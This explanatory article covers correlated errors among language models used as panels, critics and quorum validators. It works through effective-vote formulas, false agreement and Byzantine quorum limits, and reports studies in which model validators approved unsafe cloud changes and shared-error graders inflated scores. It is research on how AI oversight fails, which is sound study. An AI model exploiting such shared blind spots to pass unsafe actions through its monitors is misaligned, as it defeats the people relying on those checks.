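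Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty solutions by hand. In one problem, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, instead of the arrangement of its cells. Low overlap in failures on one set of tests can therefore hide a shared mistake that other inputs would expose. In another problem, many solutions timed out on the same large inputs, but these failures were loud, unlike those from the circle bug.

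### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

Two studies of N-version programming with coding agents found that versions often failed together but that voting still helped on average. The studies differ less in their data than in their conclusions, since Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that the approach is useful, while Nogueira and colleagues conclude that shared failures limit what it can deliver.

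Much of the disagreement comes from what each paper compares voting with. Ron and colleagues compare a group of three with a single version picked at random. Nogueira and colleagues compare it with what independence would allow and with the best single model. Compared with a random single version, voting in the launch-interceptor experiment achieved about two thirds of the possible reduction in mean failures. But groups of independent versions with the same failure rates would have averaged about 0.3 failures per million inputs, and the actual groups averaged 131, more than 400 times as many. No group could beat the best single version, because 27 versions had no failures.

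The more cautious verdict is the better guide for a designer who can test candidate programs and keep the best one. If the analyst's program has to handle new kinds of documents with no known answers to test it on, a vote among programs written by three different models offers some protection against one of them being faulty. Matching totals are still much weaker evidence of a correct answer than the independence formula implies, because all three programs may contain the same bug.

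## Do different models make the same mistakes?

In the launch-interceptor experiment, programs by different models contained the same geometry bug. But most agents in a pipeline extract figures, assess claims or choose answers rather than write programs. To guard against one model's errors, designers often give the same job to models from other companies as well. How much this helps depends on how often the models go wrong on the same inputs, and whether they give the same wrong answer when they do. Several studies have measured one or the other, using answers each model gave independently, before any discussion could make their errors converge.

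### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied error amplification. They compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

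When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

When two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to choose the same wrong option if they are more accurate. According to the study's regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies do so about 60% of the time. The figure is about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points.

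This measure only covers questions that both models get wrong, so two models that rarely fail together could still have a high match rate. The one-third baseline also assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, but exam writers usually try to include one that looks right.

Models sometimes agree on a "wrong" answer because the answer key is at fault. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all missed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro. On some of these, all 37 chose the same "wrong" option, and in all but one of those cases, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But 160 questions are little more than 1% of the benchmark, too few to explain match rates like those above.

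More recent models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 four-option questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though questions that only one or two models missed may inflate this figure.

Shared wrong answers also weaken a critic agent. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the scores were too high for models less accurate than the grader, because any mistake they shared with it counted as correct.

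### How many votes a panel is worth

The *effective number of votes* expresses the overlap in more practical terms: how many independent voters would carry as much information as a given group of correlated ones. Score each of *k* voters 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and suppose that every pair has the same error correlation φ. The variance of the average score is then (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k* times the variance of a single voter's score. For *n* independent voters it would be 1/*n* times. Setting the two equal gives

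*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

If φ is 0, all *k* votes count in full, and if φ is 1, together they count as one vote. As a panel grows, its effective number of votes approaches 1/φ but never exceeds it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The mean error correlation was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth

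9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

The first five judges supply 1.96 of these votes, and no panel with this correlation could exceed about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had the same individual error patterns but erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). With independent errors, nearly all unanimous verdicts would have been right.

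These numbers are open to a serious objection. The "right" answer for each pair is the majority choice of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately drew a third of the pairs from those on which people disagreed most. If 55 annotators chose one label and 45 chose another, nine models that all chose the second would be counted as making the same error, even though their reading is defensible. Some of the shared error therefore reflects models agreeing on a defensible interpretation.

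Kohli reports two checks that answer much of this objection. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel's nine votes were still worth only 2.67. The second check used RewardBench, a set of paired responses in which a fixed label marks the better one. There the panel was worth 1.99 votes, and the best judge scored 95.5% against the majority's 92.7%. The objection weakens the 90.9% figure and the 22-point shortfall more than it weakens the finding that nine votes are worth two or three.

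Kohli's models are no longer the newest. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on RewardBench, along with older and smaller models. Correlated errors also matter when a system averages numerical estimates instead of taking a vote. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) collected 2.5 million rough estimates of unknown quantities from 15 open models.

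| Voters | Task | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 models from 7 families | Sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| The same 9 models | RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | RewardBench | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 6 frontier and 5 small open models | RewardBench | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 30 answers from one model | Rough estimates | 0.91 | 1.1 |
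| 30 answers from different models | Rough estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 |

The three frontier judges were about 92% accurate on average, but their few errors overlapped heavily. Frontier and small models seldom failed on the same items, so adding small models to a frontier panel roughly doubled its effective number of votes, a measure that rises as errors overlap less. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. A panel of weak voters with varied errors can have a high effective number of votes and still give worse answers.

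Repetition alone did little to improve the estimates. Combining 30 answers from the same model cut the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%. If the model's errors on each question had been unbiased and independent, the cut would have been about three quarters. Mixing five models of similar accuracy lowered the error by 6.6% relative to combining answers from one model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

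Error correlations from other kinds of task can be misleading. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a mean error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, but this probably overstates how many mistakes the models share. The paper defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. By this measure, three forecasters who said 40% for every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcomes are the same for all of them.

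### When two models accept the same false claim

Pipelines more often have one model check another than use a panel of nine. If both models accept a false claim, it goes through unflagged. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls this *false agreement* and derives how often it happens.

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and let ρ be their error correlation φ, calculated over false claims only. By definition, ρ is the rate of joint errors minus *p*₁*p*₂, divided by √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). A joint error here is a false agreement, so solving for its rate, FA, gives

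FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time if the first model makes every error the second makes.

The formula explains why pairing models from different families helped so little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on five datasets. They compared families using the outputs of probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, rather than the models' written answers. With one kind of probe, the mean error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement rose from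 8.4% to 8.9%.

If both models have an error rate of 21%, about the average for the first kind of probe, they would both be wrong 4.4% of the time by chance, whatever their families. Correlated errors add 6.0 percentage points at a correlation of 0.36 and 4.3 at 0.26, so using models from different families could reduce the rate of joint errors by at most 1.7 points. Part of that reduction disappeared because the models that were the only ones from their families, and so appeared only in mixed pairs, were less accurate than average. Lowering both models' error rates from 21% to 15% would reduce joint errors by about 3.6 points even if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

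Model family is therefore a poor guide when choosing a checker. False agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing the actual pair on the actual task is much better. These rates may not carry over to a pipeline, because the models could not reason before answering and judged ready-made claims instead of each other's work.

Testing a pair normally takes claims that someone has already marked as true or false. Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that two models share some errors without any such labels. It works in three steps:

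1. Pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true.
2. Ask both models about each claim separately.
3. Count the pairs for which both models accept both claims.

Each pair has one true claim and one false claim, so a model that accepts both has accepted the false one. If both models do this, they have made the same mistake, even if nobody knows which claim is false. The share of such pairs is therefore a lower bound on false agreement. Suppose that both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and that in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. This method detects only 6 of the 10 shared errors.

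The method would almost certainly miss the reader agent's mistake. Say this year's revenue was 300 million and last year's was 280 million. Two models that both read the wrong column will accept "revenue was 280 million" and reject "revenue was not 280 million", so their answers are consistent but wrong. Without extra assumptions, no analysis of the unlabelled answers could expose the error, because the answers would look the same if revenue really had been 280 million. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the method caught 30% to 78% of false agreements in the models' direct answers, depending on the dataset.

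### Questions that every model gets wrong

If every model in a group answers a question wrongly, neither a vote among their answers nor a router, which picks one model for each question, can give the right answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) calls the share of such questions β. Any method that returns one of the models' own answers can be right at most 1 − β of the time. An aggregator that works out a new answer can in principle exceed this limit.

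Pairwise correlations cannot reveal β once there are three or more models. In the following two cases, three models each do 1,000 jobs.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs each model gets wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Jobs each pair gets wrong together | 8 | 8 |
| Error correlation of each pair | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Jobs all three get wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Jobs at least two get wrong | 8 | 24 |

In case A, all the pairs fail together on the same 8 jobs, while in case B each pair fails together on a different 8. Every measurement on single models or pairs is the same in both cases, but β is 0.8% in case A and zero in case B. The last row shows why a low β doesn't guarantee a good vote. If wrong answers match, the majority is wrong on 8 jobs in case A and on 24 in case B, which is more than a single model gets wrong.

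Chen measured β for groups of 18 to 67 models, with very different results for mathematics and science.

| Task | Questions every model missed | Best single model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 17 of 330 (5.2%) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Science (GPQA), multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 84.6% | 100% |
| Science (GPQA), free response | 10 of 79 (12.7%) | 77% | 87.3% |

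In mathematics, 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 5% or so of the problems. For every multiple-choice science question, at least one of 52 models answered correctly. The mean pairwise correlation was nearly the same for science (0.25) as for programming (0.27), although the programming tasks included some that every model failed.

The last two rows suggest that the answer format explains much of the contrast. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions, every model failed a block of them. With four options and 52 models, at least one model will nearly always be right by luck. If all 52 guessed at random, the chance that they all missed a given question would be less than one in a million. The 100% ceiling is therefore partly an artefact, because no router can distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge. Agents in a pipeline mostly produce free-form output, so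 the mathematics and free-response rows are the better guide to them.

The counts are small, however, and the 95% interval for the free-response questions runs from 6% to 22%. A panel of five language models graded the answers to those questions, so mistakes shared by the graders could have affected the result.

Real methods also fall well short of the ceiling. On a mixed set of easier benchmarks, a perfect router would have scored 4.4 points higher than the best single model, but Chen's best trained router scored only about half a point higher. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best single model was right on 90.5%, and a majority vote was right on 84.3%.

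### Where mixed panels do well

*LLMs as a Jury* provides the most favourable evidence. In its main experiment, one model wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and the paper compared several methods for picking a correct one. One method chose the answer favoured by a panel of four models from different families that had each solved the problem separately. The other methods included four verifiers, which are models trained to score solutions.

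On MATH-500, which has the kind of problem the verifiers were trained on, the panel picked a correct answer 96.6% of the time and the best verifier 95.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Three of the verifiers did clearly worse. On the science questions of GPQA, the panel scored 35.9% and the verifiers 26.8% to 32.3%, and the panel's lead was statistically significant over all but the strongest verifier. The panel relied on agreement between models and needed no labelled training data. However, every method scored under 36% on GPQA, where Chen's best single model reached 85%, so a panel might have less to correct with stronger models.

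The advantage depends on models giving different wrong answers. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 3% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. A reader agent's task of extracting a number resembles the mathematics problems in one way, since a random slip could produce almost any figure. But several models can also choose the same plausible wrong figure, such as last year's revenue printed in the next column.

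Combining different models also works better than running one model repeatedly. In *LLMs as a Jury*, the mean error correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between families. On a competition mathematics test, four models were right on 70% of problems, compared with 43% for a vote among 32 samples from one model. The test had only 30 problems, so the difference was eight problems. Chen found a smaller gain with more data, where three different models of similar accuracy beat three samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

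Similar accuracy matters because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Across all 455 possible trios from Chen's pool of 15 models, this made the majority vote on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on the harder benchmark. But the Jury paper points out that a designer often doesn't know in advance which model is best.

Labelled test cases can reveal whether models make the same mistakes, and they let a designer choose models that complement each other. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove that picking the most accurate models is best if errors are independent. For correlated errors, they add models one at a time, choosing the one that adds the most information beyond what the chosen models already provide. This beat picking by accuracy on all three of their datasets.

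### Why the errors overlap

Models can fail on the same inputs without sharing a flaw. Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to models as well as programmers: if some inputs are harder than others, failures cluster on the hard ones. How much of the measured correlation comes from difficulty depends on how a study measures difficulty. In Kohli's data, human disagreement about an item explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the small open models found each item, and the correlation between frontier judges on RewardBench hardly changed. But an item that is easy for people or small models could still be hard for frontier models, so difficulty may explain more of the correlation than either test suggests.

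Shared training data is another likely cause. Large training sets contain factual errors, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models can reproduce them, though later training removes some common misconceptions. Several models trained on the same false statement may all repeat it. In the estimates that Fortuna and Bertalanič collected, models erred in the same direction on the same questions, which fits this explanation but could also mean that the questions are misleading. Errors in the answer key explain little of the models' shared error, since removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed it by only about 5%.

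Common ancestry has a weaker effect on shared mistakes than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models built on the same architecture chose matching wrong answers more often. But they also found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, so models sold under different brand names may not be different models. Kohli found that the three most correlated pairs were all of models from different families, with the highest correlation, 0.60, between Claude and Gemini. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93.

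The prompt can also add correlation. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable pattern in which questions a single model failed together, as long as the answers were drawn independently. A pattern appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples. Rewording the prompt for a whole panel did not reduce the error correlation among Kohli's judges, and asking them to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46.

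Designers can do more about shared evidence than about any other cause of shared mistakes. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) studied a pipeline with a job much like the reader agent's. Four open models searched 15,600 annual company filings for numerical limits in loan agreements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Fixed keyword rules first selected the passages, typically about 12% of a filing, and every model received the same passages and instructions.

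To check the results, Gun had other models read a sample of the filings in full. When all four models reported a limit, the filing nearly always contained one. When all four reported none, about 5% of the filings contained one. Gun traced all 16 such misses in the sample to rules that the four models shared, including the choice of passages and the prompt's list of what to record, rather than to the models overlooking a clause that the task asked them to record. The exact rate is uncertain because it falls to about 1% under a narrower definition of a limit, and because the full readings also came from language models.

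Disagreement between models did not reveal the problem. When Gun counted limits stated in attached loan contracts as well as in the main document, each model's share of positive filings rose by nearly three points, but the disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. Comparing answers can also miss errors when three readers receive the same badly converted table. If one reader worked from the converted text and another from an image of the page, a conversion error would not reach both.

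### Three readers with correlated errors

If three readers each have a 2% error rate and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.12% of jobs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, close to the 0.39 for Kohli's panel, the majority is wrong on about 1.5%. Both figures assume, as before, that wrong votes always match. The second comes from the beta-binomial model, which *LLMs as a Jury* also uses for its predictions. It works like Eckhardt and Lee's model, with the documents' difficulties following a beta distribution with an average of *p* = 0.02.

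The spread of the difficulties depends on a parameter *k*, and a correlation of 0.4 requires

*k* = 1/0.4 − 1 = 1.5.

If the first *j* readers have all been wrong about a document, it is probably a hard one, and the next reader is wrong with probability

(*pk* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*).

With *pk* = 0.03, the steps are:

- The first reader is wrong with probability 0.03/1.5 = 0.02.
- If the first is wrong, the second is wrong with probability 1.03/2.5 = 0.412.
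- If both are wrong, the third is wrong with probability 2.03/3.5 = 0.58.
- All three are wrong with probability 0.02 × 0.412 × 0.58 ≈ 0.48%.
- A given pair is wrong while the third reader is right with probability 0.02 × 0.412 × 0.42 ≈ 0.346%. There are three pairs, so exactly two readers are wrong with probability 1.04%.

The majority is therefore wrong on 0.48% + 1.04% = 1.52% of jobs, so three-way voting cuts a 2% error rate by only about a quarter.

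| Wrong readers, per 1,000 jobs | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 941.2 | 959.9 |
| One | 57.6 | 24.9 |
| Two | 1.2 | 10.4 |
| Three | 0.008 | 4.8 |

If all three stages of the pipeline vote in this way, about 45 reports in 1,000 are wrong, compared with 59 without voting and 3.5 if errors were independent. Requiring all three readers to agree leaves 4.8 wrong figures per 1,000 jobs instead of 15.2, but it stops 35 jobs, including 25 on which two of the three readers were right.

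Adding more readers helps only a little. Five would leave 1.37% of jobs wrong, and no number of readers would bring that below about 1.1%, because on about 11 documents in 1,000 a typical reader is more likely to be wrong than right. Turkmen and colleagues prove that a similar limit exists in a related mathematical model, even with the best possible way of combining the votes.

The figure of 1.52% depends on the beta-binomial model as well as on the correlation. As cases A and B show, the same pairwise overlap can arise in different ways, and with a correlation of 0.4 the majority could be wrong on 0.8% to 2.5% of jobs. The correlation is also a guess for this task, since Kohli's judges erred on about a third of their items and the readers err on 2%. A designer could count joint failures directly on documents with known answers, but would need many documents. In 1,000 documents, all three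 readers would fail together on about five, and a count of five is consistent with a true rate between about 0.2% and 1.2%.

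## What Byzantine agreement guarantees and what it does not

Agents that take a majority vote can reach different results if they receive different votes. Byzantine agreement protocols prevent this. Suppose the analyst and the writer each ask three readers for this year's revenue. One reader tells both of them 300 million, another tells both 280 million, and the third tells the analyst 300 million and the writer 280 million. The analyst's majority is 300 million and the writer's is 280 million, so the report contradicts itself even though both agents counted correctly.

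### Three generals and one traitor

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, describe an army that has surrounded a city. Its generals can communicate only by messenger, and some may be traitors. The problem comes down to how one commander can send an order to the lieutenants so that two conditions hold:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

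In a pipeline, the commander is whichever agent supplies a value, and the lieutenants are the agents that use it. A loyal agent follows the protocol, and a traitor is any agent with a Byzantine fault, malicious or not.

With unsigned messages, three generals cannot cope with even one traitor. Compare two situations from the position of Lieutenant 1.

| | Lieutenant 2 is the traitor | The commander is the traitor |
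|---|---|---|
| Commander's order to Lieutenant 1 | Attack | Attack |
| Commander's order to Lieutenant 2 | Attack | Retreat |
| What Lieutenant 2 reports to Lieutenant 1 | "The order was retreat" (a lie) | "The order was retreat" (the truth) |

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both situations, so Lieutenant 1 must act the same way in both. The commander is loyal in the first situation, so Lieutenant 1 must attack there, and therefore attacks in the second too. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must follow the commander's order to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do opposite things, which breaks the first condition. More rounds of messages don't help if the traitor keeps lying consistently.

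Coping with *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals. Suppose some method worked with only 3*f*. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of *f* generals. One traitor among the three would control only *f* parts, which the method can tolerate, so the three could cope with one traitor. That is impossible, so no such method exists.

Four generals can reach agreement even if one of them is a traitor. The commander sends the order to three lieutenants, and each lieutenant tells the other two what it received. Each then follows the majority of its three values, or retreats if there is no majority. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies of the order, which form a majority. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and end up with the same three values, so they make the same decision. In a later note on *The Byzantine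 Generals Problem*, Lamport credits Shostak with the four-participant method and Pease with generalising it.

If signatures can't be forged, three generals can cope with one traitor. Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order from the commander, and the lieutenants can compare orders to catch a commander who signs two different ones. A signature on the reader's figure would show who sent it and that nobody had altered it, but not that it came from the right column.

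### Why quorums have to overlap

Signed messages alone do not guarantee agreement on a network with unpredictable delays. Lamport and colleagues assume that a receiver can tell when a message is missing, but on the internet a silent participant may be faulty or merely slow. Castro and Liskov designed a protocol for this setting in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999).

Suppose up to *f* of *N* participants are faulty. These may never answer, so the protocol must be able to continue with *N* − *f* replies. However, the participants that did not reply may be correct but slow, in which case *f* of the replies could come from faulty ones. The *N* − 2*f* replies from correct participants must outnumber those *f*, so *N* − 2*f* > *f*, or *N* > 3*f*. The smallest group therefore has 3*f* + 1 participants and uses a quorum of 2*f* + 1 matching votes.

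Any two such quorums contain 4*f* + 2 votes between them, but there are only 3*f* + 1 participants, so at least *f* + 1 participants belong to both. Since at most *f* are faulty, at least one participant in both quorums is correct. A correct participant never votes for two conflicting results, so the group cannot accept both 300 and 280. With four participants and a quorum of only two, one pair could accept 300 while the other accepted 280, without anyone voting twice.

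Schneider's smaller number, 2*f* + 1 copies, is enough to outvote *f* wrong outputs once all the correct copies have the same inputs in the same order. Agreeing on those inputs requires the larger number.

### What a practical protocol costs

In Castro and Liskov's protocol, one copy of the service, or replica, acts as the primary. It handles a request in five steps:

1. A client sends the request to the primary.
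2. The primary gives the request a sequence number and sends it to the other replicas.
3. Each of the others tells all replicas that it accepts this number. A replica waits for matching messages from 2*f* of them, which makes a quorum with the primary.
4. Each replica tells all the others that it has this quorum, and waits for 2*f* + 1 such messages, including its own. This keeps the order fixed even if a new primary takes over.
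5. Each replica carries out the request and replies. The client accepts a result once *f* + 1 replicas have returned it, because at least one of those must be correct.

The table counts the messages sent when every participant responds. The original method distributes a single value, while the practical protocol handles a whole request, including the replies.

| Faults tolerated | Participants | Original method, unsigned messages | Practical protocol |
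|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 29 |
| 2 | 7 | 156 | 92 |
| 3 | 10 | 3,609 | 191 |

The number of messages in the practical protocol grows roughly with the square of the number of participants. In Castro and Liskov's tests with four replicas, an operation that did nothing took 3.35 milliseconds, compared with 0.82 without replication. A file system built on the protocol took 26% longer on a software development benchmark than the same system without replication. These delays are tiny compared with a model call, which can take several seconds. For a pipeline, the main overhead is calling four models instead of one, provided ordinary software exchanges the messages. If a model had to write each message, a single decision would take dozens of calls.

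### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Castro and Liskov require replicas to be deterministic, meaning that the same request in the same state always produces the same result. A correct replica is one that runs the program faithfully, so its answer is right if the program is right. They also assume that replicas fail independently, but acknowledge that the protocol cannot mask a software error that occurs at every replica. The protocol did mask a bug they encountered while running their own system.

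Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply a meaningless value, and that a solution to the generals' problem guarantees only that every processor uses the same one. Suppose the reader copies last year's 280 million and sends it to everyone. The reader is a loyal commander under the two conditions, because it sent one value and every agent used it. The report is therefore wrong even though the protocol worked correctly.

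*Agreement* means that all correct participants accept the same result, and *validity* means that this result is right. In classical replication, validity comes from the program that the correct replicas run. When language models judge whether a report is right, there is no such program, and a model can follow every rule of the protocol and still approve a false report.

### The Honest Quorum Problem

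*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) analyses this failure. In its model, *N* validators receive the same proposed result and evidence, and each signs a vote to endorse the result, reject it or abstain. The system accepts the result when *q* validators endorse it. Up to *f* validators are Byzantine and may do anything. The rest are "honest" only in the sense that they follow the protocol by answering in time, signing correctly and never casting two conflicting votes, so they can still misjudge the result.

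He and Yu add two budgets to the usual limit on Byzantine validators:

- *e* is the largest number of compliant validators expected to endorse the same false result. More than *e* do so with probability at most δ.
- *u* is the largest number of compliant validators whose votes are expected to be unusable when the result is right, because they reject it, abstain, time out or return something the software cannot match. More than *u* votes are unusable with probability at most ε.

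Both budgets describe bad cases, not averages. As the three-model cases A and B showed, pairwise error correlations cannot determine *e*.

The quorum *q* then has to meet three conditions.

**Validity** requires a quorum *q* > *f* + *e*, because a false result can receive *f* Byzantine votes and *e* mistaken ones.

**Agreement** requires 2*q* − *N* > *f*. Any two quorums share at least 2*q* − *N* validators, and at least one of these must not be Byzantine. The budget *e* for mistaken validators does not appear in this condition, because a mistaken validator still votes only once.

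**Liveness requires *q* ≤ *N* − *f* − *u*.** A correct result must be able to pass even if all *f* Byzantine validators refuse to vote and *u* other votes are unusable.

If *e* and *u* are both zero and *N* is 3*f* + 1, the only quorum that satisfies all three is 2*f* + 1, the classical value. Agreement is certain under the model's assumptions, but validity and liveness hold only as long as the budgets are not exceeded.

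### Seven validators

Suppose seven validators review each finished report, at most one is Byzantine, and at most one other vote is unusable. Agreement requires 2*q* − 7 > 1, so *q* must be at least 5. Liveness requires *q* ≤ 7 − 1 − 1 = 5, so *q* must be exactly 5. Whether 5 is enough depends on *e*.

| False endorsements, *e* | Smallest *q* for validity | Smallest *q* for agreement | Largest *q* for liveness | Quorum that works |
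|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | None |

With *e* = 4, a quorum of 5 could consist of one Byzantine validator and four mistaken ones. A quorum of 6 would prevent that, but one refusal and one unusable vote would then block a correct report.

Even a quorum that satisfies all three conditions can let some errors through. Suppose δ and ε average 5% over reports like the 1,000 in the running example, 59 of which are wrong. Then up to about 3 wrong reports could be accepted, and up to about 47 right ones could fail to reach the quorum. He and Yu warn that such averages stop holding if an adversary can choose the documents, since hard cases may then be much more common.

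*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems in which agents pay each other for work, reports a trade-off of this kind. Language models judged 120 answers, 72 of which human raters had scored below the required standard. When two models both had to approve an answer, 17 of the 72 got through. Requiring a third model's approval as well cut this to 13, but the models withheld approval from more good answers. Requiring only two approvals out of three blocked fewer good answers but let through 34 bad ones.

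### Why more copies do not help

With *e* = 4, adding an eighth validator can make the design work if *e* and *u* stay the same, because validity then requires a quorum of at least 6 and liveness allows at most 6. But if the new validator is another copy of a model that makes the shared mistake, *e* rises to 5 and validity requires 7, while liveness still allows only 6. Each further copy raises both limits by one, so adding more copies doesn't help.

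He and Yu prove a more general limit. Suppose that on some inputs every copy of a model endorses the same false result, and that there are enough copies to fill a quorum by themselves. Then

P(the system accepts a false result) ≥ P(the copies make their shared mistake).

In the earlier voting example, every copy of the reader misreads the same 10 documents in 1,000, so the risk is at least 1% no matter how many copies vote. A designer can avoid this particular limit by making the quorum larger than the number of copies of any one model, so that a different model must also approve.

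A similar limit applies when errors overlap only partly. Sun and colleagues show that if every validator has error rate *p* and every pair has error correlation ρ, committee size alone cannot guarantee a majority error rate below ρ*p*. For example, a committee might give one shared verdict on a fraction ρ of its jobs and vote independently on the rest. The shared verdict is wrong with probability *p*, so the majority is wrong at least ρ*p* of the time, however many members there are. With a 2% error rate and a correlation of 0.4, that is at least 8 jobs in 1,000.

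In the same study, larger committees were no better at rejecting bad answers. Committees of one, three, five and seven models, deciding by majority vote, approved a median of 44 to 45 of the 72 substandard answers. Shared errors may not be the main reason, because five of the eight models in the pool approved more than half of the bad answers on their own.

### Why votes alone cannot certify truth

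No way of counting votes can guarantee that an accepted result is true. He and Yu's proof resembles the argument about the three generals. A rule that looks only at who voted, what they signed and how many agreed must accept some set of votes to be of any use. Those same votes could be cast when the result is true or when it is false and every endorser is mistaken. The rule has the same information in both cases, so it accepts the false result as well.

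This rules out a guarantee, but votes can still be good evidence. Their strength depends on how often validators endorse the same false result, which can't be determined from the votes alone. The missing information has to come from another source, such as a program that checks the result, a trusted verifier, independent evidence or a measured limit on false endorsements.

Sun and colleagues tested the difference in a payment system. Eight models each computed digital fingerprints of documents for eight tasks. The researchers then replaced the submitted fingerprints with different ones. One version of the system checked only for an authorised approval, and it paid for all 64 altered results. Another version recomputed the fingerprints and paid for none. Few business reports can be checked this completely, but parts of them can, including the analyst's totals.

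### Has anyone measured the budgets?

Nobody appears to have published measured values of *e* and *u* for language model validators. He and Yu illustrate the calculation with made-up numbers: seven copies of one model have *e* = 5 and *u* = 2, which makes every quorum impossible, while a mixed panel has *e* = 2 and *u* = 1.

Their earlier study, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), comes closest to a measurement. Agents proposed changes to cloud systems, such as deleting old backup files, and validators decided whether each change was safe. The main results come from 120 unsafe and 250 safe scenarios, each run five times.

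| Who approved the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The proposing agent, reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A quorum of validators using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A mixed quorum with specialised roles and vetoes | 0.3% | 3.1% |

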